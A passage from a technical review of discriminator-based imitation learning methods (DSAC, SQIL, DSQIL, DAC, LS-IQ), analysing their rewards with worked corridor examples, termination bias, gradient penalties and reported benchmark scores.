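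Second, they drop the entropy. Soft actor-critic adjusts α during training to keep the policy's entropy near a target, so they assume the loss need not change it. But the adjustment controls the average entropy over many states, so the policy can still become much more or less random in the demonstrated states, which are the only ones this term covers.

The value of b also departs from the formula, which gives b = 2.5 for α = 0.2 and λ_E = 1 and implies that b should change whenever α does. Nishio and colleagues found that training was stable only with a very small bonus. Getting b = 0.01 from the formula at α = 0.2 would require λ_E = 250, which makes the cloning loss a minor part of the objective. The behaviour of the version they recommend therefore comes mostly from the discriminator and little from behavioural cloning.

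### SQIL and Discriminator-Actor-Critic as special cases

If R is 0 everywhere and the bonus b is 1, DSAC's loss becomes SQIL's. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every pair produces R = 0, so SQIL corresponds to DSAC with a large bonus and a discriminator that never learns anything.

The other special case is *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) by Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), which brought off-policy learning to adversarial imitation. Nishio and colleagues obtain its loss by setting b to 0 and replacing soft actor-critic with TD3, an off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus. The match is inexact because DAC trains its Q-function on transitions from the agent's replay buffer, while DSAC also uses the expert's transitions.

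DSAC is much closer in practice to DAC than to SQIL because its bonus is very small. Comparing it with DAC would therefore reveal the most about what DSAC adds, but the experiments compare it only with SQIL.

### The corridor with an exact discriminator

In states that the agent visits but the expert never does, the ideal discriminator, e/(e + p), is 0 for every action. With a perfectly trained discriminator, the reward in these states is therefore still constant, as in SQIL, but lower than SQIL's 0.

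In the corridor example, an agent might have explored only the part from 300 to 500 steps away. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so suppose the designer limits D to between 0.001 and 0.999. Every action in the explored part then earns −6.9, and every recorded expert step earns +6.9. If the unexplored stretch also earns −6.9, the reward equals SQIL's multiplied by 13.8, minus 6.9. At γ = 0.99, moving one step closer from d steps away raises the discounted return by 13.8 × 0.99^(d−1). At 500 steps, this is 0.09, compared with 0.007 for SQIL.

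That increase is unlikely to help much. Larger rewards made hardly any difference to van Seijen and colleagues' Q-learner. They do help a soft agent with a fixed temperature, but DSAC raises its temperature when the policy becomes less random than the target, which offsets much of the effect. The agent also still needs an unbroken chain of transitions to the data.

A smooth discriminator can be just as flat. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) studied image generators trained to fool a discriminator. They proved that if the real and generated examples occupy separate regions, some smooth discriminator classifies all of them correctly and has zero slope at every one. In their construction, D is constant around each region, out to a third of the distance between them. In the corridor that distance is 300 steps, so D is 1 up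 to 100 steps from the demonstrated region and 0 from 200 steps onwards. All of its slope lies in between, where neither the expert nor the agent has been. An agent at 300 steps could walk 100 steps towards the demonstrated region without any change in reward.

They proved a similar result for regions that cross, as long as both are thin, like two curves in a plane, and do not line up exactly. Discriminators can also approach this state quickly. When Arjovsky and Bottou froze a partly trained image generator and trained a new discriminator against it, accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates.

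Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, repeated the experiment with a simulated humanoid learning to walk from recorded motions. Their discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 updates, even against a policy that had trained on 5 million samples, and its output on the agent's motions fell rapidly to zero. DSAC updates its discriminator once for every step of the latest episode, so a 1,000-step episode leads to 1,000 updates. With that many updates, the discriminator could easily become flat unless something restrained it.

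### The corridor with a sloping reward

Now suppose the discriminator is imperfect in a way that helps the agent, with log-odds of 2 − 0.1d at distance d. The agent's reward is 2 per step in the demonstrated region, 1 at a distance of 10 and −8 at 100. Each step closer raises the reward by 0.1, regardless of γ.

The agent keeps that advantage until the point at which it would have arrived anyway, so being one step closer is worth

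0.1 × (1 + γ + … + γ^(d−1)) = 0.1 × (1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

The table compares this with the corresponding values for SQIL's constant reward.

| Distance | Constant reward, γ = 0.9 | Sloping reward, γ = 0.9 | Constant reward, γ = 0.99 | Sloping reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 100 steps | 0.00003 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 6.3 |
| 500 steps | about 10⁻²³ | 1.0 | 0.007 | 9.9 |

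The incentive to approach the data grows with distance and then levels off under the sloped reward, whereas it disappears with distance under the constant reward. The agent also doesn't need a complete chain of transitions to the data. It can compare two neighbouring states to learn which has the higher reward, so an agent 500 steps away can start improving after a few moves.

Nishio and colleagues hoped for this benefit. But the formula 2 − 0.1d does not follow from the discriminator's training objective, whose optimum is D = 0 at all of these distances. The slope has to come from the network's smoothness or from a restriction on its training.

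### What makes a real discriminator slope

DSAC does restrict its discriminator. It uses a penalty from Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*. Training repeatedly picks an expert example x and a generated example y, chooses a random point on the straight line between them, and adds to the loss

λ × (slope of D at that point)²

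The penalty is smaller when D changes gradually. If D has to fall from 1 to 0 within 500 steps, an even decline incurs one five-hundredth of the penalty for a drop in a single step. With an even decline, D changes by 0.002 per step, which changes the log-odds by at least 0.008. At γ = 0.99, being one step closer is then worth at least about 0.8 at a distance of 500, over 100 times as much as under SQIL. So the penalty could plausibly produce the slope that DSAC needs, and the slope would weaken in inverse proportion to distance instead of exponentially.

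Exploration tends to flatten this ramp. If the agent wanders from 500 steps away to 50 and back, every state on its route enters the training data labelled as the agent's. The classification loss then pushes D towards 0 along the whole route, and most of the remaining slope moves into the last 50 steps. The penalty counteracts this to a degree set by its weight λ. Thanh-Tung and colleagues note that a discriminator with an extremely large λ cannot distinguish anything, which would give DSAC a constant reward of 0.

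A reward that rises gradually toward the demonstrations may also lead the agent the wrong way. The penalty smooths D along straight lines in input space, and Thanh-Tung and colleagues acknowledge that these lines may pass through regions that contain neither real nor generated examples. In a corridor that bends, the straight line to the demonstrations can pass through a wall. A car that is sideways may have almost the same coordinates as one on the track and still need a long manoeuvre to reach that state.

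The architecture of DSAC's discriminator is of limited help outside the training data. The network has two hidden layers of 100 *tanh* units. Because *tanh* levels off for large inputs, the log-odds also level off as the input moves far enough in any one direction.

Measurements on trained discriminators have found only weak or noisy slopes. Diwan and colleagues added disturbances of increasing size to expert motions and recorded the discriminator's output at several stages of training. The output fell on average with distance from the expert data, but the spread at any given distance was large compared with the average, so a single step towards the data could easily lower the reward.

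Diwan and colleagues also stopped updating the policy and kept training the discriminator. The reward for the unchanged policy still varied widely, although less so for policies that had trained longer. They explain that the discriminator learns to separate the expert from the current agent rather than from everything else. After the policy changes, the agent may enter states where the discriminator has had no training. The humanoid policies still learned to walk, and they leave open why adversarial methods work as well as they do.

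A slope that points the right way may also be too shallow for the agent to follow. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a tabletop game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to strike a ball. They took held-out expert data, varied only the distance between peg and ball, and recorded the discriminator's log-odds. The log-odds fell with every increase in distance, so the discriminator had learned that experts stay near the ball. But they changed by only 0.09 in total, which is less than the change from a single step in the sloping corridor, and D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. The agent did not exploit the signal and drifted passively towards the centre.

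Sohm and colleagues do not conclude that the shallow slope caused the failure. The expert's speed commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the agent's were at the limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator could therefore tell the two apart by speed alone, without learning much about position. The same could happen in an unseen state, where a discriminator may rely on whatever feature most easily separates the agent from the expert, even if that feature is unrelated to the way back.

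A discriminator with too many parameters can give misleading rewards even on a very simple problem. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) tested GAIL on a task in which the right action depends only on the sign of one number. The paper reports that an oversized discriminator gradually overfitted its training data and gave arbitrary rewards in part of the space, although GAIL still found the expert's policy.

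A discriminator can also move an agent across a plateau without a lasting slope. If the agent lingers at one end of the corridor, the discriminator trains on more and more agent data from there, and a limited network may give nearby, less visited states a slightly higher D. The agent moves to those states, the discriminator adapts, and D becomes higher elsewhere. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the adversarial reward as this kind of exploration mechanism, which keeps the agent moving by changing. However, the changing reward pushes the agent away from familiar states, which leads back towards the demonstrations only if the corridor is closed behind the agent. The paper also warns that the reward can be unreliable where expert data are sparse, and can lead the agent away from the intended behaviour.

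### DSAC on four simulated robots

Nishio and colleagues tested DSAC on four tasks in PyBullet, a physics simulator, including the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. The expert, an agent trained with the true reward for 3 million steps, supplied four demonstrations. DSAC and SQIL trained for 1 million steps at γ = 0.99, with ten random seeds each. All the runs used the same four demonstrations, so the differences between seeds reflect variation in training but not in which episodes were recorded.

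Plain DSAC's performance dropped significantly on Hopper and Walker2D. Nishio and colleagues fixed this by treating the end of an episode separately, a method they took from DAC, and DSAC then outperformed SQIL on all four tasks. The fix matters because log-odds rewards are mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then tend to end episodes early to avoid further penalties. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also links poor results of some reward formulas to mostly negative rewards. An agent far from the demonstrations has a particularly strong incentive to end the episode early, since it may receive only negative rewards on the way back.

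On simple tasks, DSAC may learn more slowly than SQIL because it has to learn the reward first. Nishio and colleagues say the choice between them depends on the task. On Walker2D, stopping after about 200,000 steps gives good performance, but on complex tasks performance may fall before the agent has fully imitated the expert. Early stopping is also harder in real use than in a benchmark, because an imitation learner normally has no true score that would show when performance peaks.

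### Why DSAC's rewards shrink to zero

Once the agent matches the expert, an exact D is 0.5 and the log-odds are 0. In experiments by Nishio and colleagues, the reward for demonstrations was large at first and gradually approached zero as imitation improved. They suggest using this reward to measure progress, which is not possible with SQIL's fixed labels.

The measure depends on a discriminator that generalises. Thanh-Tung and colleagues proved that two finite samples from continuous distributions share no examples, with probability 1, even if the distributions are identical. A network with enough capacity can therefore memorise four demonstrations and keep assigning D = 1 to them and D = 0 to a perfect imitator. Their penalty counters this by pushing D towards 0.5 as the two sets of examples begin to overlap. The replay buffer also delays the move towards 0.5, because it holds up to 500,000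 transitions and the discriminator still compares the expert with the agent's older, worse behaviour.

An agent that always starts far away can never bring all its rewards to zero. If it spends the first 100 steps of every 1,000-step episode in the corridor and then behaves exactly like the expert, it visits the expert's pairs 0.9 times as often as the expert does, counting all steps equally. An exact discriminator gives these pairs a reward of log(1/0.9), about 0.11. The corridor keeps the lowest possible reward because the expert never goes there. The agent therefore still has a reason to leave, but any guidance inside the corridor depends on the discriminator's slope.

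### DSQIL: keeping the reward between 0 and 1

Furuyama, Kuyoshi and Yamane (2024), in *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator*, proposed a related method, DSQIL, with a different motive. They suspected that once the agent has made progress, SQIL's reward of 0 for its expert-like transitions acts as noise. DSQIL uses the discriminator's output directly:

- the agent's transitions earn D/2
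- the expert's transitions earn D/2 + 1/2

Early in training, D is near 1 for the expert and near 0 for the agent, so the rewards are close to SQIL's 1 and 0. If the agent comes to match the expert, D becomes 0.5 and the rewards become 0.75 and 0.25.

The extra ½ comes from the same completed square as DSAC's bonus, with α = 1 and λ_E = 1. Furuyama and colleagues remove the leftover values by assuming γ = 1, as SQIL does, and then dropping the value of the starting state. Their experiments use γ = 0.99, so the equivalence with behavioural cloning is again only approximate.

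An exact discriminator would give DSQIL the same average reward as SQIL, whose effective reward already equals D. In half-and-half batches the expert supplies a fraction D of the copies of a given pair, so DSQIL's average reward for the pair is

D/2 + D × 1/2 = D

With the discriminator, the two labels for the same pair differ by ½ instead of 1, so the Q-function has less noise to average out. This fits the stated motive, but it doesn't help in an unseen state, where an exact D is 0 and the agent's reward is 0, as in SQIL.

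Even an inexact, sloping discriminator gives DSQIL less direction far from the data than it gives DSAC. With the earlier log-odds of 2 − 0.1d, DSAC's reward rises by 0.1 with each step closer, at any distance. DSQIL first converts the log-odds into a probability between 0 and 1, so one step closer raises its reward by about 0.01 at a distance of 10, 0.00002 at 100, and 10⁻²² at 500. Bounding the reward protects the agent from extreme values, but it also makes the reward nearly flat again far from the data.

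### DSQIL's scores

Furuyama and colleagues compared DSQIL with SQIL and behavioural cloning on three tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, using 2 to 32 demonstrations. The table gives average scores over 50 test episodes and omits the results for 16 demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | SQIL | DSQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 2,767 | 3,002 | 2,887 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,011 | 3,114 | 3,202 |
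| Hopper | 8 | 3,052 | 3,157 | 3,263 |
| Hopper | 32 | 3,241 | 3,288 | 3,273 |
| Walker2D | 2 | 797 | 2,112 | 3,521 |
| Walker2D | 4 | 2,001 | 3,799 | 3,987 |
| Walker2D | 8 | 2,110 | 3,990 | 3,930 |
| Walker2D | 32 | 3,757 | 3,906 | 3,922 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 382 | 114 | 99 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 599 | 144 | 1,608 |
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 2,622 | 1,874 | 4,515 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 3,351 | 4,637 | 4,714 |

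DSQIL's large gains over SQIL are on Walker2D with two demonstrations and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, with four or eight. Elsewhere the two score about the same. DSQIL beats SQIL in nine of the 15 combinations. Furuyama and colleagues write that DSQIL does better than SQIL on HalfCheetah regardless of the amount of data, but with two demonstrations it scored 99 against SQIL's 114. Both essentially failed there, and behavioural cloning did better than either.

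The reliability of the scores is also hard to judge because Furuyama and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated the training. SQIL's score on HalfCheetah with eight demonstrations averages 1,874 with a spread of 2,151, so one good or bad run could change the comparison considerably.

With 32 demonstrations, SQIL learned faster than DSQIL on Hopper and Walker2D but slower on HalfCheetah. Furuyama and colleagues attribute DSQIL's delay on the easier tasks to its discriminator, which takes time to train and may produce unjustified rewards until then. Nishio and colleagues gave a similar explanation for DSAC's slower start.

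During training on HalfCheetah, the agent's reward rose while the expert's fell. Both changes occur because D moves towards 0.5 as the agent's behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's. The discriminator's contribution, D/2, approaches 0.25 for both sets of transitions, so only the fixed ½ still separates their rewards. Furuyama and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments, but they warn that accuracy might decline with longer training. They suggest that the convergence could help an agent that should surpass the expert and hinder one that should match it.

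### The missing test of a distant start

Neither paper describes a test in which the agent starts outside the demonstrated region. This omission leaves DSAC's central claim untested, but it matters less for DSQIL, which has a different stated motive. A better score from an ordinary start could come from less contradictory labels, the gradient penalty or more informative rewards near the recorded states, even if the agent is no better at returning from far away.

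Having only two or four demonstrations does leave more states unseen, so the gains with little data are weak evidence in DSAC's favour. The closest direct evidence counts against DSAC, since GAIL did worse than SQIL in the shifted Lunar Lander test by Reddy and colleagues. But the two also used different learning algorithms, so the result does not show how DSAC would perform.

A clean test would replace the discriminator's log-odds with SQIL's constant rewards and keep DSAC's learning algorithm, expert replay and episode handling the same. It would start the agent progressively farther from the demonstrations. If the discriminator's reward helps the agent return by rising as it nears the demonstrations, DSAC's advantage over the constant reward should grow with distance, at least until the reward flattens out. Recording the reward as the agent returns would show whether this rise was responsible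 for the advantage.

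## Discriminator-Actor-Critic: bias and instability in a learned reward

DSAC took its treatment of episode endings from Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), which Kostrikov and colleagues designed to correct two faults in GAIL. The first is *termination bias*, an unintended incentive, created by the sign of the reward, to end or prolong episodes. The second is that GAIL can need up to 25 million steps of practice on a simulated robot. Both faults matter more when the agent starts far from the demonstrations, because it may receive only penalties on the way back and needs a reward that stays steady long enough for value estimates to spread.

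### An incentive to loop

Many versions of GAIL use the reward −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. This reward is never negative, and the agent receives zero reward after an episode ends, so an agent that finishes its task loses the reward it could have collected by continuing.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states: a start, a middle state and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. Another agent goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and only then to the goal.

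Each of the expert's two actions makes up half of its behaviour. The looping agent takes four actions, two of them from start to middle and one from middle to goal. An exact discriminator, e/(e + p), therefore gives these rewards:

- start to middle: D = 1/2, reward log 2 = 0.69
- middle to goal: D = 2/3, reward log 3 = 1.10
- middle back to start: D = 0, reward 0

At γ = 0.99 the returns are

expert's path: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

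loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop earns more than the expert's path. Kostrikov and colleagues print the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms, but the base does not affect the ranking. For the expert's path to earn more, the first reward would have to be less than 2% of the second, but it is 63%. A discount rate below about 0.73 would also make the expert's path earn more, but then almost no value would reach a distant state.

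An agent that moves back and forth between the first two states forever does better still, because it earns 0.69 on every second step, which adds up to 35. Even if the discriminator then raised the reward for the goal step to 6.9, finishing at once would earn only 7.5. A car that has returned from the grass could similarly circle near the recorded states without ever completing the lap.

### An incentive to quit

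The reward log D has the opposite fault because it is never positive. The log-odds reward has the same fault in most states far from the demonstrations, where it is negative.

This makes a large difference in the previous section's sloping corridor, where the log-odds at distance d are 2 − 0.1d. An agent 100 steps away receives −8 for its first step, −7.9 for the next, and so on. At γ = 0.99, the rewards on the walk back add up to −246. The demonstrated region then gives a reward of 2 per step, which is worth 200 on arrival and 73 from the starting point, bringing the total to −172. If the agent can end the episode immediately, for instance by driving into a wall, it receives −8 once and nothing afterwards.

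From any distance d, the return for walking back is

1190 − 10d − 990 × 0.99^d

which falls below zero at about 70 steps. Beyond that distance, every step towards the demonstrations improves the reward, and the agent still does best to quit. A reward that points the right way is therefore not enough if its level is wrong.

On Hopper and Walker2D a robot can quit by falling, which probably explains why plain DSAC's scores dropped there.

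### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Both failures come from the assumption that everything after the end of an episode is worth zero. Zero is the worst outcome available when all other rewards are positive, and the best when they are all negative. DAC drops the assumption. It lets the discriminator set a reward for the absorbing state:

1. Every state gets an extra number, which is 0 in ordinary states and 1 in the absorbing state. All other numbers in the absorbing state are 0.
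2. When an episode ends, its last transition leads into the absorbing state, and one more transition leads from the absorbing state to itself. The demonstrations get the same treatment.
3. The discriminator and the Q-function train on these transitions as they do on any others.

If the absorbing state gives a reward of r per step, entering it is worth r/(1 − γ), or 100r at γ = 0.99. Both agents end up in that state in the three-state example, so suppose that D = 0.5 there and the reward is 0.69 per step. The absorbing state is then worth 69, and the expert reaches it two steps sooner. With the other rewards unchanged, the return is now higher for the expert's path (69.7) than for the loop (69.0).

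In the corridor, quitting at 100 steps returns −8 + 99r. Quitting is worse than walking back if r is below about −1.7, which corresponds to D below 0.16. D can easily fall that low when the expert never ends an episode early, because the absorbing state then appears only in the agent's data.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tried using r/(1 − γ) directly in the calculation instead of having the Q-function learn it, and found this much less stable. This is likely because any change in the discriminator's output is immediately multiplied by 100.

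### What DAC achieved

With four demonstrations for each simulated robot, DAC needed about a tenth as much practice as GAIL on average because it learns off-policy. DAC beat GAIL on every task within 1 million steps.

Two further experiments isolate the bias. In the first, Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so that the reward, −log(1 − D), was 0.69 for every action in every state. An agent trained on this reward scored about 1,000 on Hopper, a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. It used no demonstrations and learned only to stay upright, because falling would have stopped the reward. Much of a method's score on such a task can therefore come from the sign of its reward.

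The second experiment used a simulated robot arm and human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. The arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. DAC learned quickly, but the agent with the always-positive reward and no treatment of the absorbing state failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

### Several ways to end an episode

DAC uses the same absorbing state however an episode ends. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, point out that this can hide the difference between success and failure. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the absorbing state appears in the demonstrations and may earn a high reward. At D = 0.6 the log-odds are 0.41, and entering the state is worth about 40, whether the agent reached the goal or fell into lava. The discriminator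 can still penalise the fatal last step, but that penalty has to outweigh all the reward that follows.

Jena and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds with 1,000 short demonstrations. In one, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In another, it must reach a goal without touching lava. Their on-policy version of DAC settled on poor policies in the tasks where an episode could end in failure, as did GAIL with the reward log D. Even where reaching the goal was the only ending, this version of DAC learned more slowly than GAIL. They suggest that learning the absorbing state's reward is unstable, and that matching the expert's visits to one more state takes more interaction with the environment. The tenfold reduction in interaction that Kostrikov and colleagues reported comes from comparing an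 off-policy learner with an on-policy one, so it does not rule out this effect.

Their alternative keeps the ordinary end of an episode and uses the log-odds, which they call a *neutral* reward because it can be positive or negative. They support it with an idealised calculation in which the discriminator gives a reward of R for the expert's action in any state and −R for any other action. An agent that stops just short of the goal and alternates between wrong and right actions then receives −R, +R, −R and so on. The discounted return from this sequence is −R/(1 + γ), while the return from finishing is R, so finishing is always better. If wrong actions gave a reward of 0 instead, the loop would be better whenever γ exceeded about 0.62.

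In the paper's experiments, the neutral reward did about as well as existing methods when episodes could end in only one way, and much better when they could end in several. But the calculation assumes a discriminator that can predict what the expert would do in every state. In the corridor, such a discriminator would give a reward of R for each step back. A real one has no expert data there, so it penalises the agent for being in the corridor at all. DSAC failed on Hopper and Walker2D with the same neutral reward, so the log-odds are neutral only in states that both the agent and the expert visit.

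### LS-IQ: a fixed price for ending

A fixed reward makes the end of an episode easier to value. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) starts from IQ-Learn, which has no separate discriminator. IQ-Learn learns a Q-function and derives from it the same implied reward as regularised behavioural cloning. To keep training stable, it penalises the square of this reward on both the expert's and the agent's transitions.

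Al-Hafez and colleagues proved that this penalty, with equal weights, amounts to pulling the implied reward towards 1/c on the expert's transitions and −1/c on the agent's, where c is the strength of the penalty. For c = 1 the targets are 1 and −1, and the best average reward for a pair is

(e − p)/(e + p)

For an exact discriminator, this equals 2D − 1, which is SQIL's effective reward rescaled from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. The reward is −1 for every action in an unseen state that the agent visits, so it is still flat along the corridor but is now negative. An agent that walks back from 100 steps away gets a return of −63 from the walk and 37 from the region, or about −27 in total. If the end of an episode were worth zero, as IQ-Learn assumes, the agent would do better to end the episode than to walk back.

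Because its rewards are fixed, LS-IQ can use the formula r/(1 − γ) that was unstable in DAC. At γ = 0.99, an ending is worth −100 in the agent's data and 100 in the expert's data. Quitting in the corridor then returns −100, so the agent should walk instead. LS-IQ assigns these values to the final transition rather than to one shared absorbing state, which in principle resolves the objection about multiple endings. A fall into lava occurs only in the agent's data, so its value stays at −100. If both the agent and the expert reach a goal, the two values average out.

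LS-IQ also clips the Q-function's targets to the possible range, from −100 to 100, and sets the target for every expert transition directly to 100. This fixed target should help an agent far from the demonstrations, because the demonstrated states have their full value almost from the start, so it can spread to other states sooner. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify the fixed target only by intuition and acknowledge that it biases the Q-function towards expert data, but it greatly improved performance.

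LS-IQ tested its rule for handling the end of an episode on a task where a point starts in one of four squares and has to reach an area in the middle. Entering a red zone, which the expert never visits, ends the episode. The agent reached the middle consistently with LS-IQ's rule but not with IQ-Learn's. On six simulated robots, LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. The basic version of IQ-Learn did badly on Hopper, Walker2D and a humanoid called Atlas, all of which can fall and end the episode early.

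The later paper *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* tries to learn the formula that turns D into a reward. It observes that most attempts to stabilise adversarial imitation adjust the discriminator's training instead, and that the standard formulas come from theory that does not account for stability.

### A reward that moves while the agent learns from it

Even when the end of the episode is valued correctly, a learned reward can fail because it keeps changing. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) studies this problem in SAM, an off-policy method much like DAC, and identifies three difficulties.

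Errors in the learned reward accumulate in the Q-function, as do the Q-function's own errors. Raising the discount factor helps value reach an agent far from the demonstrations, but it also lets more of the discriminator's errors accumulate.

The Q-function's target also changes during training. DAC and SAM store transitions without rewards and compute the reward with the newest discriminator each time they draw a transition from the buffer. This *relabelling* keeps old transitions from carrying out-of-date rewards, but the same transition can have a different reward each time it is drawn. Value that has spread 50 steps down the corridor may be based on a reward that the discriminator has since revised. Blondé and colleagues tried to stabilize learning by rescaling returns with running averages. This never helped, and it made results significantly worse on Hopper and Walker2D. They suggest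 that the averages retained old rewards when the Q-function had to adapt quickly.

Finally, DAC's discriminator compares the expert with the wrong distribution. GAIL takes the agent's examples from the current policy, but DAC takes them from the replay buffer, which mixes the behaviour of many past policies. The ideal log-odds therefore become log(e/b), where b is the average occupancy of the policies in the buffer.

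Suppose the buffer holds equal amounts of data from ten policies, and only the newest ever visits a certain pair. If the newest policy visits it exactly as often as the expert, b is a tenth of e, and the reward is log 10, or 2.3, instead of 0. If it visits the pair three times as often as the expert, the reward is still 1.2 instead of −1.1. The reward thus encourages the agent to overshoot the expert's frequency until the buffer reflects the agent's current behavior.

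*Importance weights* would correct this by multiplying each old example by p/b, the ratio of the current policy's occupancy to the buffer's. Kostrikov and colleagues note that these ratios are hard to estimate and can make the discriminator's updates very noisy. They left the weights out and found that DAC worked well.

### Limiting the slope

Blondé and colleagues argue that these problems become manageable if the reward has no sharp peaks. A discriminator that memorises the demonstrations produces a narrow peak in reward at each recorded state-action pair. The Q-function reproduces these peaks, and the policy is then optimised towards them.

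The formal version of "no sharp peaks" is *Lipschitz continuity*. A function f is k-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k × (distance between x and y)

A *gradient penalty* like DSAC's encourages this. DSAC's version pushes the slope of D towards zero on the lines between the agent's examples and the expert's. Blondé and colleagues push it towards k instead, with the penalty

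λ × average of (slope of D − k)²

and they set k = 1 and λ = 10. In their tests, aiming for a slope of zero did poorly unless λ was very small.

They trained agents on simulated robots with ten demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 steps. Without the penalty, the off-policy agents collected hardly any reward on all but the easiest task. Two other ways of restraining the discriminator, normalising its weights and smoothing its labels, helped but left the agents far below the expert. With the penalty, the agents came close to the expert's score. On-policy GAIL did not need the penalty and peaked sooner without it on two robots. This difference between on-policy and off-policy agents supports the view that the problem arises when a Q-function learns from its own estimates.

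Orsini and colleagues compared 500,000 agents and found that explicit limits on slope were always among the best options, but that more ordinary methods often did equally well. These included weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Blondé and colleagues' claim that the limit on slope is necessary is therefore too strong, though they reply that these methods also limit the slope indirectly.

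They also proved a link between the slope of the reward and that of the Q-function. Assume that the environment and the policy are deterministic and smooth, and that the reward is δ-Lipschitz. Let C be a bound on how much one step can magnify the square of a small difference between two situations. If γ²C is below 1, they state, the Q-function is Lipschitz with constant

δ / √(1 − γ²C)

This constant is too small. The proof treats the squared length of a sum as if it could not exceed the sum of the squared lengths, which is false when the terms point the same way. An environment in which the state never changes is a counterexample. There C = 1, and at γ = 0.99 the formula allows a slope of about 7δ, but the same reward repeats forever and the true slope can be 100δ. The triangle inequality gives a correct bound under the same condition:

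δ / (1 − γ√C)

It is still true qualitatively that a smooth reward gives a smooth Q-function, as long as the environment does not magnify differences too much. At γ = 0.99, the limit is only about 1% per step. A robot losing its balance or a car starting to skid is likely to exceed that limit, and the bound then becomes too large to be useful over a long episode.

### Whether a limit on slope creates a slope

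Blondé and colleagues propose that the gradient penalty also guides the agent. In their account, reward rises gradually along the smoothed lines between the two sets of examples, forming a kind of automatic curriculum that leads the agent to the demonstrations.

Their evidence comes from applying the penalty in different places. One variant applied it at random points around the expert's examples, and another at random points around the agent's. Both did much better than no penalty, but the version with connecting lines scored higher and was more stable on all but the easiest task. They also measured how often the discriminator stayed within the limit at the states the agent visited. It nearly always did with the connecting lines and almost never did without a penalty. Variants that stayed within it more often also scored higher.

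These measurements cover only the size of the slope, not its direction. A flat reward has zero slope, so it satisfies every Lipschitz limit. The penalty with k = 1 does discourage slopes below 1, but a one-sided version that penalizes only steeper slopes worked equally well, so the agents evidently did not need a minimum slope. Even a slope of the right size can point sideways instead of toward the demonstrations, because the penalty combines changes in all directions into one number.

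The limit on D's slope also works over a shorter distance than the picture of a path suggests. D ranges from 0 to 1, so with k = 1 it can make the full rise within one unit of distance, which in these experiments is about one standard deviation of a single measurement. If the agent is five units from the data, D can stay at 0 for the four units nearest the agent and rise to 1 over the last, without breaking the limit or misclassifying anything. To guarantee a slope all the way from the agent to the data, k would have to be at most one divided by the agent's distance, here 0.2. The designer would need to know that distance in advance, and the agent must not have filled the space in between with its own examples, which pull D down to 0.

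The reward formula then determines how much of the discriminator's slope reaches the agent. The slope of −log(1 − D) is the slope of D divided by 1 − D, and the slope of log D is the slope of D divided by D. The table applies four formulas to the sloping corridor at 100 steps, where D is about 0.0003.

| Reward | Reward at 100 steps | Gain from one step closer | Best choice if ending is worth zero |
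|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.0003 | 0.00004 | Continue |
| log D | −8.0 | 0.1 | Quit |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −8.0 | 0.1 | Quit |
| 2D − 1, the average in LS-IQ | −0.999 | 0.00007 | Quit |

Blondé and colleagues favour −log(1 − D) because its slope stays close to that of D when D is near 0, as it is early in training, while the slope of log D can grow without limit. In their tests it performed far better than the alternatives, including the log-odds. The advantage shrank on HalfCheetah, where an episode can't end early, so some of it probably came from the bonus for staying upright. The same property is a weakness when the agent is far from the demonstrations, because the reward doesn't give it a clear direction. Log D and the log-odds do, but their slopes are the hardest to control, and both need a penalty for ending an episode early.

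### Convergence guarantees

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that convergence proofs for adversarial imitation learning hold only for small policy updates. It derives a non-adversarial form that avoids this restriction, and shows that AIRL is a special case of it.

DAC trains its discriminator on old data, a practice that had no theoretical support until Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*. They proved that the agent's average shortfall against the expert over K rounds of updates tends to zero as K grows, even without importance weights, provided that each reward update uses data from only the most recent policies and the number of these policies grows more slowly than √K. Slightly old data still describe the current policy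 because small updates keep neighbouring policies similar.

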